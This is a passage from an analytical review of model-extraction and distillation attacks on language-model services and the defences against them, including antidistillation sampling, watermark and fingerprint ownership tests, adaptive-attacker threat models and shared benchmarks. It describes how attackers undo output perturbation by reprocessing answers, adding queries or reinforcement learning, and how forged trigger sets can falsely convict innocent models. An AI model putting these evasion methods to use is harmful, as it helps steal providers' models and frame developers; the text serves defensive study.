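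Diao and colleagues also derive a bound on the gap between a surrogate's error on its training data and its error on new data. With K accounts and T queries per account, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT) under ordinary sampling but only 1/√T under the simplest version of the defence. With 50 accounts, the defence therefore makes the bound about seven times as large. When queries differ in content, the bound shows a clear disadvantage for the attacker only if the queries fall into far fewer buckets than there are accounts. The image experiment used 50 accounts and 250 buckets (ImageNet's thousand classes grouped in fours), so its results do not follow from the bound.

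The language experiments trained three student models on answers from a much larger one. The experiments imitated sorting errors by having queries in the same bucket share random numbers only 70% of the time.

| Benchmark and surrogate | Before training | Ordinary sampling | Lossless sampling | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.59% | 73.39% | 62.72% | 64% |
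| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.70% | 73.16% | 60.13% | 74% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.54% | 28.18% | 22.47% | 61% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.20% | 32.66% | 27.57% | 81% |
| HumanEval (programming), Qwen2.5-7B | 56.70% | 71.95% | 65.20% | 56% |

The attacker loses between 5 and 13 points but keeps more than half of the gain in every case. The paper's discussion of GSM8K gives smaller remaining gains than the scores in its table imply.

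"Lossless" describes the answers that one account receives, not the computation and storage that the defence requires. The provider must work out the meaning of every query, look up its bucket and store counts for every account. Diao and colleagues expect existing search systems to keep the delay to milliseconds and the storage manageable.

Some legitimate customers also receive less varied outputs. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that this would affect academic teams who send similar prompts from many accounts, and suggest that providers give them separate access without the defence. Other groups could be affected without knowing it. If five colleagues each ask the same question to check an answer, and none of them has sent a question to that bucket before, they may receive the same answer five times and mistake the repetition for agreement. The image experiment could not show this loss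 of variety, because it measured the quality of pictures sent to a single account.

### False claims of ownership

Provenance defences and lineage verification can also harm developers who never queried the target, sometimes by accident. If a provider tests 10,000 unrelated models and accuses every model whose p-value is below 0.001, it should expect to make about ten false accusations. Tests on unrelated models can show how often an honest accuser makes this mistake, but they don't cover dishonest accusers.

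*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies dishonest accusers. In the schemes it examines, a model's owner prepares a trigger set, a collection of inputs with unusual labels that only the model and its copies should give. The owner registers the set with a timestamp. In a dispute, a judge runs the suspect model on the set and upholds the claim if the share of matching labels exceeds a threshold.

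A dishonest accuser fills the trigger set with adversarial examples that fool many independently trained models in the same way, so an innocent model will give the unusual labels too. The timestamp does not prevent this, because the accuser can prepare the set before the innocent model exists. For CIFAR-10, the team trained ten extra models to find examples that transfer well. This took a little over three hours on one graphics processor, with 18 minutes for each model and 14 for the trigger set.

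The judge can set the threshold in three ways. A lenient judge sets it at the highest score among independent models, which catches most thieves but makes false claims easy. A strict judge sets it at the lowest score among known copies, which protects the innocent but misses more thieves. The third option is the average score of both groups, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues consider the most sensible in practice.

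The table gives their CIFAR-10 results when the innocent model differed from the accuser's in both architecture and training data. Lukas is a fingerprint, which the owner finds in a finished model. The others are watermarks, which the owner adds to a model or its answers.

| Scheme | Lenient threshold | Average threshold | Strict threshold | Innocent model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | 10.0% | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% |
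| EWE | 1.8% | 32.9% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
| Li | 23.0% | 61.5% | 100.0% | 94.3% |
| DAWN | 1.0% | 38.5% | 76.0% | 69.3% |
| Lukas | 28.0% | 57.5% | 87.0% | 94.3% |

At the average threshold, the judge would wrongly convict the innocent model under all five schemes. At the strict threshold, the paper's figures show that both Li and DAWN withstand the attack in this setting, although the paper states that only Li does. Li's protection is of little use, though, because a thief could escape a 100% threshold by changing the label of a single trigger picture.

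The attack also worked on Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial service that identifies features of faces. The team made the trigger sets using a model trained on a public collection of faces, without knowing Rekognition's architecture or training data. Rekognition matched about 68% of the labels, which is above the strict thresholds for all of the same five schemes (2% to 59%). *FIT-Print* (2025) finds the same weakness in other fingerprinting methods, and reports that even FGSM, the simplest way to make adversarial examples, is enough to falsely claim some independent models.

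Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the judge should train several independent models and reject any trigger set that would lead to those models being judged stolen too. An accuser who could bring many disputes might learn to evade this check, so the judge would have to limit disputes or make them expensive. Developers can also train their own models to resist adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this cut the innocent model's score on the trigger set from 94.3% to 32.5%, but also cut the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. Under the Adi scheme, 32.5% is still above the average threshold, so the developer would still lose the case.

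## The attacker assumed when a defence is tested

How much output perturbation lowers a surrogate's score depends on what the attacker does with the altered answers. Suppose a surrogate would score 60% without the defence. One attacker trains on the altered answers as they arrive and reaches 40%, while another prepares them more carefully and reaches 55%. The same defence lowers the first attacker's score by 20 points and the second's by 5, so a figure for its effectiveness means little unless the researcher says which attacker it refers to.

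Most published tests assume a passive attacker, who does nothing in response to the defence. Libon and colleagues at ETH Zurich examined seven evaluations of output perturbation, including those of antidistillation sampling and *DistillGuard*. In six of them, the attacker asks each question once, receives only text, and trains on it without filtering or editing. The seventh also gives the attacker token probabilities but is otherwise the same. The number of questions was based on the size of a benchmark dataset, not on an estimate of what attackers can do. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), a later defence paper, also criticises existing studies for largely assuming naive distillation.

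Some papers do state the limits of their attacker. *Let Them Steal* (2026) proposes a defence meant to make attackers waste their queries, and assumes an attacker who knows the task and the query budget but nothing about the defence. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) makes a modest claim with a clear scope: its defence can increase the error of the attacks evaluated, within the query budgets tested. It leaves attackers who model the defence to future work.

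### Query budget, data budget and interface profile

Libon and colleagues propose that every claim about a defence should specify the query budget, data budget and interface profile, which they write as (Q, D, P).

Many studies use one number for both budgets, but the difficulty of finding or writing good new prompts limits D, while the attacker's money and access limit Q.

The interface profile covers three stages of an exchange with the service:

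- The input stage includes the prompt and anything else the customer controls, such as the temperature, earlier turns of the conversation or the opening words of the reply.
- The processing stage covers what the provider does to the answer after the defence has acted, such as filtering, shortening or summarising it.
- The output stage covers what comes back, which may be text alone or text with token probabilities.

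These features differ between providers and change over time. DeepSeek's interface lets customers write the opening of a reply, for example, while Anthropic removed that option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A test result therefore applies to a particular service at a particular date.

This framework does not count anything the attacker does on their own computers, including editing the answers and training the surrogate. Libon and colleagues justify this by saying that providers control access to the service but not what happens afterwards. So (Q, D, P) describes a set of attackers, from one who trains on the raw answers to one who makes the best possible use of them. Two researchers can state the same three specifications and get different results because one tested a more capable attacker.

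### Retesting antidistillation sampling

Libon and colleagues applied the framework to antidistillation sampling, which shifts the target's word choices towards ones that should harm a surrogate. They closely copied the original experiment, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the target, Qwen2.5-3B as the provider's proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the surrogate. The data budget was 5,231 questions from GSM8K, or 70% of the dataset used. They focused on five defence strengths at which the target still answered at least 70% of questions correctly.

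They first kept the original limits of 5,231 calls and 5,231 questions, and changed only the assumption that the attacker uses the answers unprocessed. Simple processing, which needed no extra calls and no knowledge of the defence, recovered much of the surrogate's lost accuracy. The stronger settings had left the surrogate less accurate than before distillation in the original test, but with processing it became more accurate at all five strengths.

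The team then raised the query budget in steps to four times the data budget, or 20,924 calls, using the same questions, and accuracy rose with it. At the three weakest settings, about 10,500 calls were enough for the surrogate to almost match one trained on answers sampled in the ordinary way. At the stronger settings, near-complete recovery took as many calls as a legitimate customer would need to get correct answers. The team estimated this number by interpolating between the budgets it tested. Libon and colleagues conclude that changing a single number in the threat model can change the surrogate's loss from 40% to only a few percent.

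The larger query budget explains only part of that difference. The 40% comes from the strongest of the five settings in the original test, where the attacker did no processing. The runs with larger budgets all included processing, and the clearest recoveries at a fixed budget came at weaker settings. Processing had already recovered much of the loss at 5,231 calls, so the extra calls can account only for the rest. That makes the 40% no more reliable, because the evidence indicates that two modest changes to the assumed attacker, adding processing and allowing more calls, are enough to remove most of it.

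Changing the interface profile to allow one more input feature raised accuracy by a further five percentage points or so at every query budget. With the larger budgets, the surrogate almost fully recovered at all five strengths.

The defence withstood the extra calls at the strongest setting tested, where the size of the query budget made almost no difference. But that setting is well outside the range where the target stays 70% accurate, and it badly damaged the service. Even at a weaker setting, the target solved only 67% of the questions within 16 attempts.

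### A game between provider and attacker

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) includes the attacker's response in its definition of a defence. The provider first chooses how to alter the target's answers, and the attacker then chooses how to use what the provider releases.

Let T be the probability distribution of the undefended target's answers, R the distribution the provider releases, and S the mix of answers that the attacker effectively trains on. Let v(x, y) be the value to the surrogate of training on answer y to question x. The outcome of the game is

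V(ε, ρ) = min over R, then max over S, of the average of v(x, y),

where R must stay within a distance ε of T, and S within a distance ρ of R. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over questions, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The limit ε keeps the service useful, because the provider can't move far from the answers the target would normally give. The limit ρ restricts how selective the attacker can be. It also prevents the attacker from training on answers the provider never released, since the distance would then be infinite. A passive attacker has ρ = 0 and must take R as it comes.

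A hypothetical example shows why the assumption matters. Half of a target's answers are useful to a surrogate (value 1) and half are useless (value 0), so a passive attacker gets an average value of 0.5. A provider with ε = 0.19 can cut the useful share to about 20%, which lowers the passive attacker's average to 0.2. But an attacker with ρ = 0.19 can still get an average of about 0.48 by relying more on the useful answers, which is nearly as much as a passive attacker gets with no defence.

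Allouah and colleagues measured this gap using the same target, proxy and surrogate as the antidistillation sampling experiments. They also tested Product-of-Experts, their own defence, which needs less compute and blends the target's word probabilities with those of a small model. The passive and adaptive attackers trained on the same released answers and differed only in how much weight they gave each answer.

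| Benchmark and defence | Target's accuracy | Surrogate, passive attacker | Surrogate, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowers the passive attacker's score by 23 points and the adaptive attacker's by 5. Adaptation makes almost no difference in the rows without a defence, so its benefit comes from undoing the defence rather than from being a better way to train.

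The choice of attacker also affects which defence a provider would choose. On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling is five points better than Product-of-Experts against the passive attacker but two points worse against the adaptive one. The two-point difference could be chance, since each figure is an average of only three runs with a standard error of more than one point. Product-of-Experts takes 1.64 times as long as the undefended target to generate answers, compared with 2.93 times for antidistillation sampling, so a provider that expects adaptive attackers has little reason to use the slower method.

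Allouah and colleagues deliberately tested a weak attacker, which sends no new queries, does not choose its questions and does not rewrite anything. They call the leakage they measured a lower bound because a more capable attacker could extract at least as much. The experiments test how an attacker responds to a given defence, but neither defence was designed by finding the best release against an attacker who will adapt. A provider that planned for adaptation might do somewhat better than these results.

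### Testing after further training

The tests described so far measure the surrogate as soon as it has finished training on the target's answers. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a serious attacker would then train the surrogate further with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Developers of reasoning models routinely combine distillation with reinforcement learning.

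The team tested antidistillation sampling with two surrogates, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B. The targets were larger Qwen2.5 models (1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters) already trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems, before and after the surrogate's own reinforcement learning. The weak, medium and strong settings lowered the target's accuracy by a relative 10%, 30% and 86%.

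| Training data from the target | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Unaltered answers | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Weak defence | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Medium defence | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Strong defence | 13.1% | 34.3% | not tested | not tested |

The medium defence lowered the Qwen surrogate's score by 7.3 points when the team tested the surrogate immediately. When the team instead assumed that the attacker would continue training with reinforcement learning, and changed no other assumption, the surrogate trained on defended answers scored 0.7 points higher than the one trained on unaltered answers.

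This is weaker evidence of a broken defence than it first appears, because a defence had almost nothing to protect. Reinforcement learning alone took the Qwen model to an average of 40.3% (top row), and the target's unaltered answers added only 0.3 points to the final average. The answers did help on two of the three benchmarks, raising the final score from 36.9% to 39.4% on Minerva Math and from 35.4% to 36.8% on MATH500. The weak and medium defences removed hardly any of the gain on Minerva Math but most or all of the gain on MATH500. Differences of this size need caution, because in another run reported in the same paper, with nearly the same set-up and no defence, the average was 41.6% instead of 40.6%.

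The Llama surrogate is a better test, because unaltered answers still raised its score by 3.6 points after reinforcement learning, and the defence still worked. The weak setting lowered the surrogate's score by 1.4 points before reinforcement learning and by 5.6 points after it. With either setting, the surrogate ended up below the 24.3% it would have reached without the target's answers. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that the defence can work in some cases, but suggest that the surrogate may simply have had a worse teacher. They also doubt that a provider would accept even a 10% fall in the target's accuracy. Testing before reinforcement learning therefore understated the protection in this experiment and exaggerated it in the other.

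Their case for including further training holds without these two experiments. They trained five small models by distillation followed by reinforcement learning, and all five did better than with reinforcement learning alone. The gain was 0.5 to 1.3 points for three Qwen2.5 models, 6.2 for Llama-3.2-3B and 6.8 for a Gemma model. An attacker who wants the best surrogate would therefore use both methods. The Qwen models also seem a poor choice for testing whether a defence survives further training, because they gain so little from distilling the target.

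The team also tested returning a summary instead of the full reasoning. When the target was an open model, a Llama surrogate trained on only summaries and final answers at first did worse than one trained on the full reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the two were about equal on the harder benchmarks. The final results were similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. This is stronger evidence against a defence than the Qwen experiment, because in the open-model test the target's answers clearly improved the surrogate's final score. However, all the surrogates had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and all the tasks were mathematical.

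### What a passive test can prove

*DistillGuard* tests nine defence configurations against a passive attacker and says this gives "a lower bound on defense effectiveness". It correctly argues that a defence which fails against this attacker will also fail against cleverer ones, but this implies an upper bound on effectiveness.

Let s(a) be the score of the surrogate that attacker a obtains despite the defence. An attacker who can do everything the passive one can, and more, is free to fall back on the passive method. The best score across all attackers is therefore at least s(passive). If s₀ is a fixed score that the provider wants to keep attackers from reaching, then

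s₀ − max s(a) ≤ s₀ − s(passive).

The left-hand side is the protection against the best attacker, and the right-hand side is the protection a passive test measures. The passive test gives a lower bound on what attackers can get and an upper bound on protection. Later in the paper, *DistillGuard* correctly calls its measurements upper bounds, which contradicts its earlier description.

A finding that a defence failed therefore deserves more trust than a finding that it worked. *DistillGuard* reports that most of its configurations barely affected the surrogate, and this also holds for attackers who use stronger methods with the same models. The same can't be assumed of its one large success, in which removing the reasoning from answers sharply lowered the surrogate's mathematics score. Even the first finding may not hold for other models, because the target and surrogate both came from the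 Qwen family, and the paper notes that defences might work better when the two models are less alike.

The inequality needs the same s₀ on both sides. If a researcher compares each attacker with what that attacker would have achieved without the defence, the loss can grow as the attacker gets stronger. This happened with the Llama surrogate under the weak defence. Further training raised its score from 17.1% to 22.3%, but the score with unaltered answers rose even more, so the loss went from 1.4 to 5.6 points. An attacker who noticed this could ignore the answers and reach 24.3%, so the defence could lower their score by at most 3.6 points, which is how much the unaltered answers would have added.

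### Choosing an attacker

One view is that researchers should assume the strongest attacker their stated rules permit. Libon and colleagues point to a long record of defences that passed tests against fixed attackers and then failed against attackers who adapted to them. These include defences against adversarial examples, alterations meant to protect artists' pictures, and safeguards against prompts that make language models misbehave. Javaheri and colleagues add that the likely attackers are rival AI companies, which would presumably use as many calls and as much computing as they can get. A provider also cannot count on keeping its defence secret. Libon and colleagues cite a leak of source code from Anthropic's Claude Code that exposed two such defences.

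On the other hand, assuming an attacker without limits makes almost any defence look worthless. Suppose the answers needed for a good copy cost $65,000 without a defence and $260,000 with one. The defence has failed against an attacker who will pay anything, but an attacker who could build a comparable model independently for $200,000 would have no financial reason to buy the answers. Libon and colleagues accept this point when they advise researchers to base both budgets on what an attacker could afford compared with the next-best alternative, and to use the interface the provider will actually offer.

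The cost of local computing is harder to settle. Editing text costs so little that treating it as free is reasonable. But Javaheri and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as the most compute-intensive part of training a language model after its initial training, and they lacked the resources to use it on models above 3 billion parameters. It could cost a small attacker more than the queries, though a company that would put its model through reinforcement learning anyway pays little extra. The limit ρ in *The Distillation Game* does not settle the cost, because it measures how selective an attacker is and has no obvious equivalent in money.

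Researchers could resolve much of the disagreement by treating an attacker's method and resources separately. Calls, prompts and computing cost every attacker something, so it makes sense to limit them and report results at several levels. A better method may cost almost nothing to use once someone has published it, so there is little reason to assume that an attacker with a given budget will use a poor one. Researchers can show how much the method matters by changing it and keeping everything else the same. The benchmark in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* does this by training one surrogate on the defended answers as received and another on rewritten versions, with identical training settings.

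Even then, surviving one adaptive attacker is little evidence that a defence will survive another. *Antidistillation is Cheap* reports that a paraphrasing program failed to undo its defence. It also tests a stronger language model as the rewriter, but assumes that the attacker does not know which styles the defence uses. In a separate GSM8K experiment with antidistillation sampling, Allouah and colleagues found that a simple filter raised the surrogate's accuracy only from about 33% to 35%, while their adaptive attacker reached 51% with the same released answers. A researcher who had tried only the filter could have truthfully reported that the defence withstood an attacker who tried to counter it.

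## Shared benchmarks and why none has become the standard

Results from different papers would be much easier to compare if every researcher used the same target, starting data, query budget and measures. Researchers have built several shared benchmarks for this purpose. MeBench tests attacks on commercial services. *DistillGuard* tests defences for language models against one simple attack. MEA-Bench, which Liu and colleagues built for the comparison cited throughout the earlier sections, tests several attacks and defences together.

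### MeBench and commercial services

Liang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, asked whether findings from laboratory models also hold for commercial services. Their platform, MeBench, contains four attacks, eleven surrogate models and six datasets. They studied services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Face++ that recognise emotions in photographs of faces or classify the sentiment of text. By default, the attacker queried a service with 80% of a dataset, and the team tested the surrogate on the other 20%. The team announced four measures of success but defined only three: accuracy, fidelity and adversarial fidelity, which is how often the surrogate and the service agree on adversarial examples.

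The basic attack sends randomly chosen inputs and trains a copy on the answers. On one face dataset, it reached about 64% fidelity against Amazon's service and about 84% against Microsoft's. Part of the gap may exist because Amazon's service sorts faces into eight emotions and Microsoft's into seven.

Liang and colleagues then compared their results with six conclusions from earlier papers.

| Earlier conclusion | Result in MeBench |
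|---|---|
| Using the target's architecture makes an attack much more effective | Most surrogate architectures did about equally well |
| More complex surrogates do better | Size mattered little, and pre-training mattered more |
| Semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled data to the training, saves many queries | It raised fidelity by 1.1 to 5.9 points on average but lowered adversarial fidelity |
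| Active learning saves many queries | It gained less than one point and often did worse than random choice |
| Querying with adversarial examples improves an attack | The effect on fidelity was mixed, and sometimes strongly negative |
| Perturbing the probabilities is an effective defence | Rounding them cost the attacker 1.7 points on average against Amazon, with mixed results against Face++ |

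They call the conclusion about adversarial examples inconsistent with their results, and the other five conclusions partially inconsistent. Two of the comparisons are weaker than they appear in the table. Outsiders can't see the architecture of a commercial model, so the team could not test whether matching it helps. To test the defence of perturbing probabilities, they only tried rounding, which turns any probability from 0.5 to 0.7 into 0.6, for example. Other perturbations might work better.

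The evidence on active learning is stronger, because the team compared it with random choice on the same services, using the same numbers of queries. *Attackers Can Do Better* also found that choosing queries cleverly helped only a little when the attacker already had good data. For text, the gain from pre-training is large enough to be convincing. Against Amazon's sentiment service, pre-training raised one surrogate's fidelity from 54% to 79% and another's from 36% to 85%.

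MeBench also shows that a surrogate's measured fidelity can depend heavily on the test data. A surrogate trained on Amazon's answers to pictures from KDEF, a collection in which people pose exaggerated expressions, had 78% fidelity on other KDEF pictures but between 33% and 37% on the three other collections of faces.

### DistillGuard's nine defences

*DistillGuard* tests every defence with the same models, prompts and training settings. The target model, Qwen3-14B, answers each of 10,000 prompts once (3,000 on mathematics, 3,000 on programming and 4,000 open-ended). Each defence alters these stored answers, and a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trains on the altered answers. Because every defence starts from the same answers, random variation in the target's output can't explain a difference between two defences.

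Three of the nine configurations have another model paraphrase the answers, each allowing it more freedom than the last. Another three replace 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. The last three either remove the working or cut answers off after 512 or 1,024 tokens.

The table shows the surrogate's scores on MATH-500 (competition mathematics), HumanEval+ (programming) and MT-Bench (open-ended conversation, marked out of ten by a language model). The last column shows the share of its own score that the target loses, averaged over the three tests. *DistillGuard* uses this to measure how much worse the service becomes for customers.

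| Defence | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | MT-Bench | Target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Freest paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| 512-token limit | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| 1,024-token limit | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

*DistillGuard* measures protection by dividing the surrogate's score with the defence by its score without the defence, so a ratio of 1 means no protection. Of the 27 ratios from nine configurations and three tests, 26 lie between 0.930 and 1.026. The exception is 0.463, on the mathematics test when the defence removes the working.

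In that one success, the defence also cut the target's own score on MATH-500 from 78.4% to 12.6%, well below the 31.4% scored by the attacker's copy. If the defence only deletes the working from a finished solution, the final answer should survive, and the target should still score about 78%. The much lower score suggests that the procedure also lost or damaged many final answers. The copy would then have trained on damaged answers, and the experiment would not show how much the missing working harmed it.

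The 26 ratios near 1 are also hard to interpret because *DistillGuard* does not report the surrogate's score before distillation. If the surrogate already scored 60% on MATH-500, training on the target's answers added 7.8 points. The 512-token limit would then have removed 3.4 of those points, or 44% of the gain, although its published ratio of 0.950 suggests almost no protection. If the surrogate instead started at 67%, there was hardly any gain for a defence to remove.

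The tests are also small. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so the range from 89.0% to 93.9% is only eight problems. On MATH-500, the choice of problems alone gives each score a standard error of about two points. The paper reports one training run per defence, so differences of two or three points are weak evidence. The collapse in mathematics is much too large for this noise to explain.

### Six attacks under the same conditions

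*DistillGuard* can't show whether a defence that fails against one attack works against another. As far as Liu and colleagues know, MEA-Bench is the first benchmark to test this for language models across several kinds of attack and defence.

In the attack comparison, the target is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and every surrogate starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attacker receives only text. Liu and colleagues assembled a pool of 100,000 prompts, 80% of them real messages that people sent to chatbots and the rest questions from eleven public datasets. Each attack may send 1,000 queries. Four attacks use the same prompts from the pool and, where possible, the same stored answers, while the other two construct their own queries as part of their method.

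Accuracy is the average score on six tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. Fidelity is the BERTScore similarity between the surrogate's and the target's answers to 3,000 further prompts, rescaled so that unrelated texts score about zero. Repetition is the share of four-token sequences in an answer that repeat an earlier one.

| Attack | Method | Accuracy | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
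| SeqKD | Trains directly on the target's answers | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| SODA | Continues from SeqKD and learns to prefer the target's answers to the surrogate's own | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| Model Leeching | Puts questions into templates and trains only on the answer text extracted from each reply | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| QEDKS | Expands a few starting questions through templates and follow-up questions | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
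| LoRD | Repeatedly compares the surrogate's attempts with the target's answers | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | Trains the surrogate against a second model that learns to tell its answers from the target's | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

SeqKD and Model Leeching are equally accurate but differ widely in fidelity. Liu and colleagues suggest that Model Leeching keeps the solutions in the target's answers but discards their form, so its surrogate can solve the tasks without writing like the target. QEDKS has the highest fidelity but is two points less accurate than SeqKD.

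The average accuracy also hides differences between tests. Model Leeching scores 63.35% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 58.64% for SeqKD. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, SeqKD scores higher, with 84.84% compared with 77.48% for Model Leeching. GAD has the lowest average but the highest GSM8K score, 86.05%.

For four of the attacks, Liu and colleagues also tried 100 and 10,000 queries.

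| Attack | Accuracy, 100 queries | Accuracy, 10,000 queries | Fidelity, 100 queries | Fidelity, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70% | 60.54% | 0.343 | 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86% | 61.44% | 0.344 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% | 56.30% | 0.337 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88% | 57.69% | 0.350 | 0.350 |

Only SODA is more accurate with 10,000 queries than with 100, and by just 0.58 points. SeqKD's surrogate begins to repeat itself heavily, with its repetition score rising from 0.12 to 0.46.

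The table shows that more data can produce a worse copy when the training recipe is fixed. Liu and colleagues kept the surrogate from the end of each training run and did not adjust the main training settings to the number of queries. An attacker with a validation set would notice the decline and stop earlier or change the settings. The results do not mean that extra answers harm a sensible attacker, who could always discard 9,900 of them and train on the remaining 100.

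### Ten defences and an uneven grid

For the defence tests, Liu and colleagues switched to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the target and Qwen2.5-7B as the surrogate. They report results for 27 of the 60 possible pairings of six attacks and ten defences, using SeqKD, SODA and QEDKS as the attacks. The results of the three query detectors on SeqKD also apply to the other attacks that send the same prompts.

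Three of the defences Liu and colleagues tested are forms of output perturbation: antidistillation sampling; DOGe, which trains part of a model to write answers that are harder to learn from; and Trace Rewriting, which rewrites each answer before release. The table gives the surrogates' average accuracy.

| Attack | Unaltered answers | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
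| SeqKD | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
| SODA | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |

Antidistillation sampling lowers QEDKS's score by 3.5 points and SeqKD's by 0.8, but raises SODA's by 0.6. Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to how the attacks use the answers. Their training settings could also explain why QEDKS loses more than SeqKD. QEDKS trains for twice as many passes and at ten times the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights. Its surrogate may have lost more because it learned more from the answers, whatever their quality. Running SeqKD with the QEDKS settings would separate the two explanations.

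The query detectors also gave uneven results. Two of them, MMD and SEAT, flagged every batch of QEDKS queries but at most 5% of SeqKD's batches. This is plausible, since QEDKS builds its questions from templates and follow-ups, while most of SeqKD's are messages that real people wrote. Neither detector raised a false alarm, but Liu and colleagues tested only four ordinary batches, so each detector's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. The third detector, PRADA, has a reported false-alarm rate of 25%, which is one of the four batches.

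The provenance signals mostly failed to pass into the surrogates. One result also casts doubt on using the Radioactivity method as evidence. A QEDKS surrogate trained on marked answers had a p-value of 2.54 × 10⁻⁸, and the matching surrogate trained on unmarked answers had almost the same value, 2.61 × 10⁻⁸. The first value would look like proof of copying if it were reported alone. A valid test should produce a value as low as the second by chance in only about one in 38 million unmarked models, so something other than the mark must have triggered it.

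Liu and colleagues also had an attacker rewrite the marked answers before training a SeqKD surrogate, using the Llama models. Radioactivity had lowered the p-value from 0.901 to 0.309, still far too high to support an accusation, so there was little evidence to remove. Translating the answers into French and back raised the p-value to 0.797 but cut the surrogate's accuracy from 58.05% to 48.62%. Paraphrasing raised it to 0.528 and lowered accuracy by two points, though fidelity fell by more than half.

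DuFFin, the lineage test, measures how often a suspect model agrees with the target on 508 multiple-choice questions. Liu and colleagues compared each of three extracted surrogates with each of four controls, and the surrogate scored higher in only two of the 12 pairs, when chance would give about six. But the controls were an odd choice. Three of the four are Qwen models like the target, including the model the surrogates started from, and the closest match to the target was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The experiment may show mainly that DuFFin can't tell an extracted copy from a relative by the same developer. That would still be a serious weakness, because attackers often start from a public model in the target's family.

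### What the missing baselines leave open

MEA-Bench does not report the surrogates' scores before extraction in either its main text or its appendices, so readers cannot tell how much any of the six attacks extracted.

The results with 100 queries suggest that the answer may be very little. SeqKD updates the surrogate's weights once per 32 answers, so 100 answers allow only three or four small updates. Its surrogate still scores 60.70% with a fidelity of 0.343, and the other three attacks give similar figures. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct probably scored about this well before the attacks, since the same developer trained it and the target as general assistants. In that case, the attacks differ mostly in how much they damage a capable model. QEDKS has almost the same fidelity at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, so it may lead only because its training changed the surrogate's style least.

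The missing scores matter just as much for judging the defences. With the Qwen models and no defence, SeqKD's fidelity is −0.019, so its answers resemble the target's no more than unrelated texts would, and no defence could usefully reduce that. If Qwen2.5-7B scored about 57% on the six tests before the attack, no defence could usefully reduce its accuracy either, and the small effect of the defences on SeqKD is not evidence of how strong or weak they are.

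MEA-Bench also reports no repeated training runs, and Liu and colleagues call their comparisons descriptive. Two results for SeqKD with the Llama models and 1,000 queries give an accidental hint of the size of the uncertainty. SeqKD scores 61.10% with a fidelity of 0.337 in the attack comparison, but 58.29% and 0.374 as the baseline for the rewriting tests. MEA-Bench does not explain the difference, which may come from a change in procedure rather than chance. Still, 2.8 points is more than the gap between SeqKD and QEDKS and more than eight of the nine accuracy changes in the table of defences.

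The accuracy rankings of SeqKD, SODA and Model Leeching are therefore meaningless, because they rest on differences of hundredths of a point. The large differences are more trustworthy. Model Leeching's loss of fidelity appears at 1,000 queries and grows at 10,000, and two detectors flagged all 20 batches of QEDKS queries.

### Why no standard has formed

Researchers can already download code for MeBench and MEA-Bench, so a lack of software is not the main obstacle. One difficulty is that attackers have different goals. Someone who needs a model that solves problems has no reason to prefer SeqKD to Model Leeching, while someone who wants to imitate the target's answers should avoid Model Leeching. Researchers designing a benchmark with one ranking would have to choose which of these goals to rank by.

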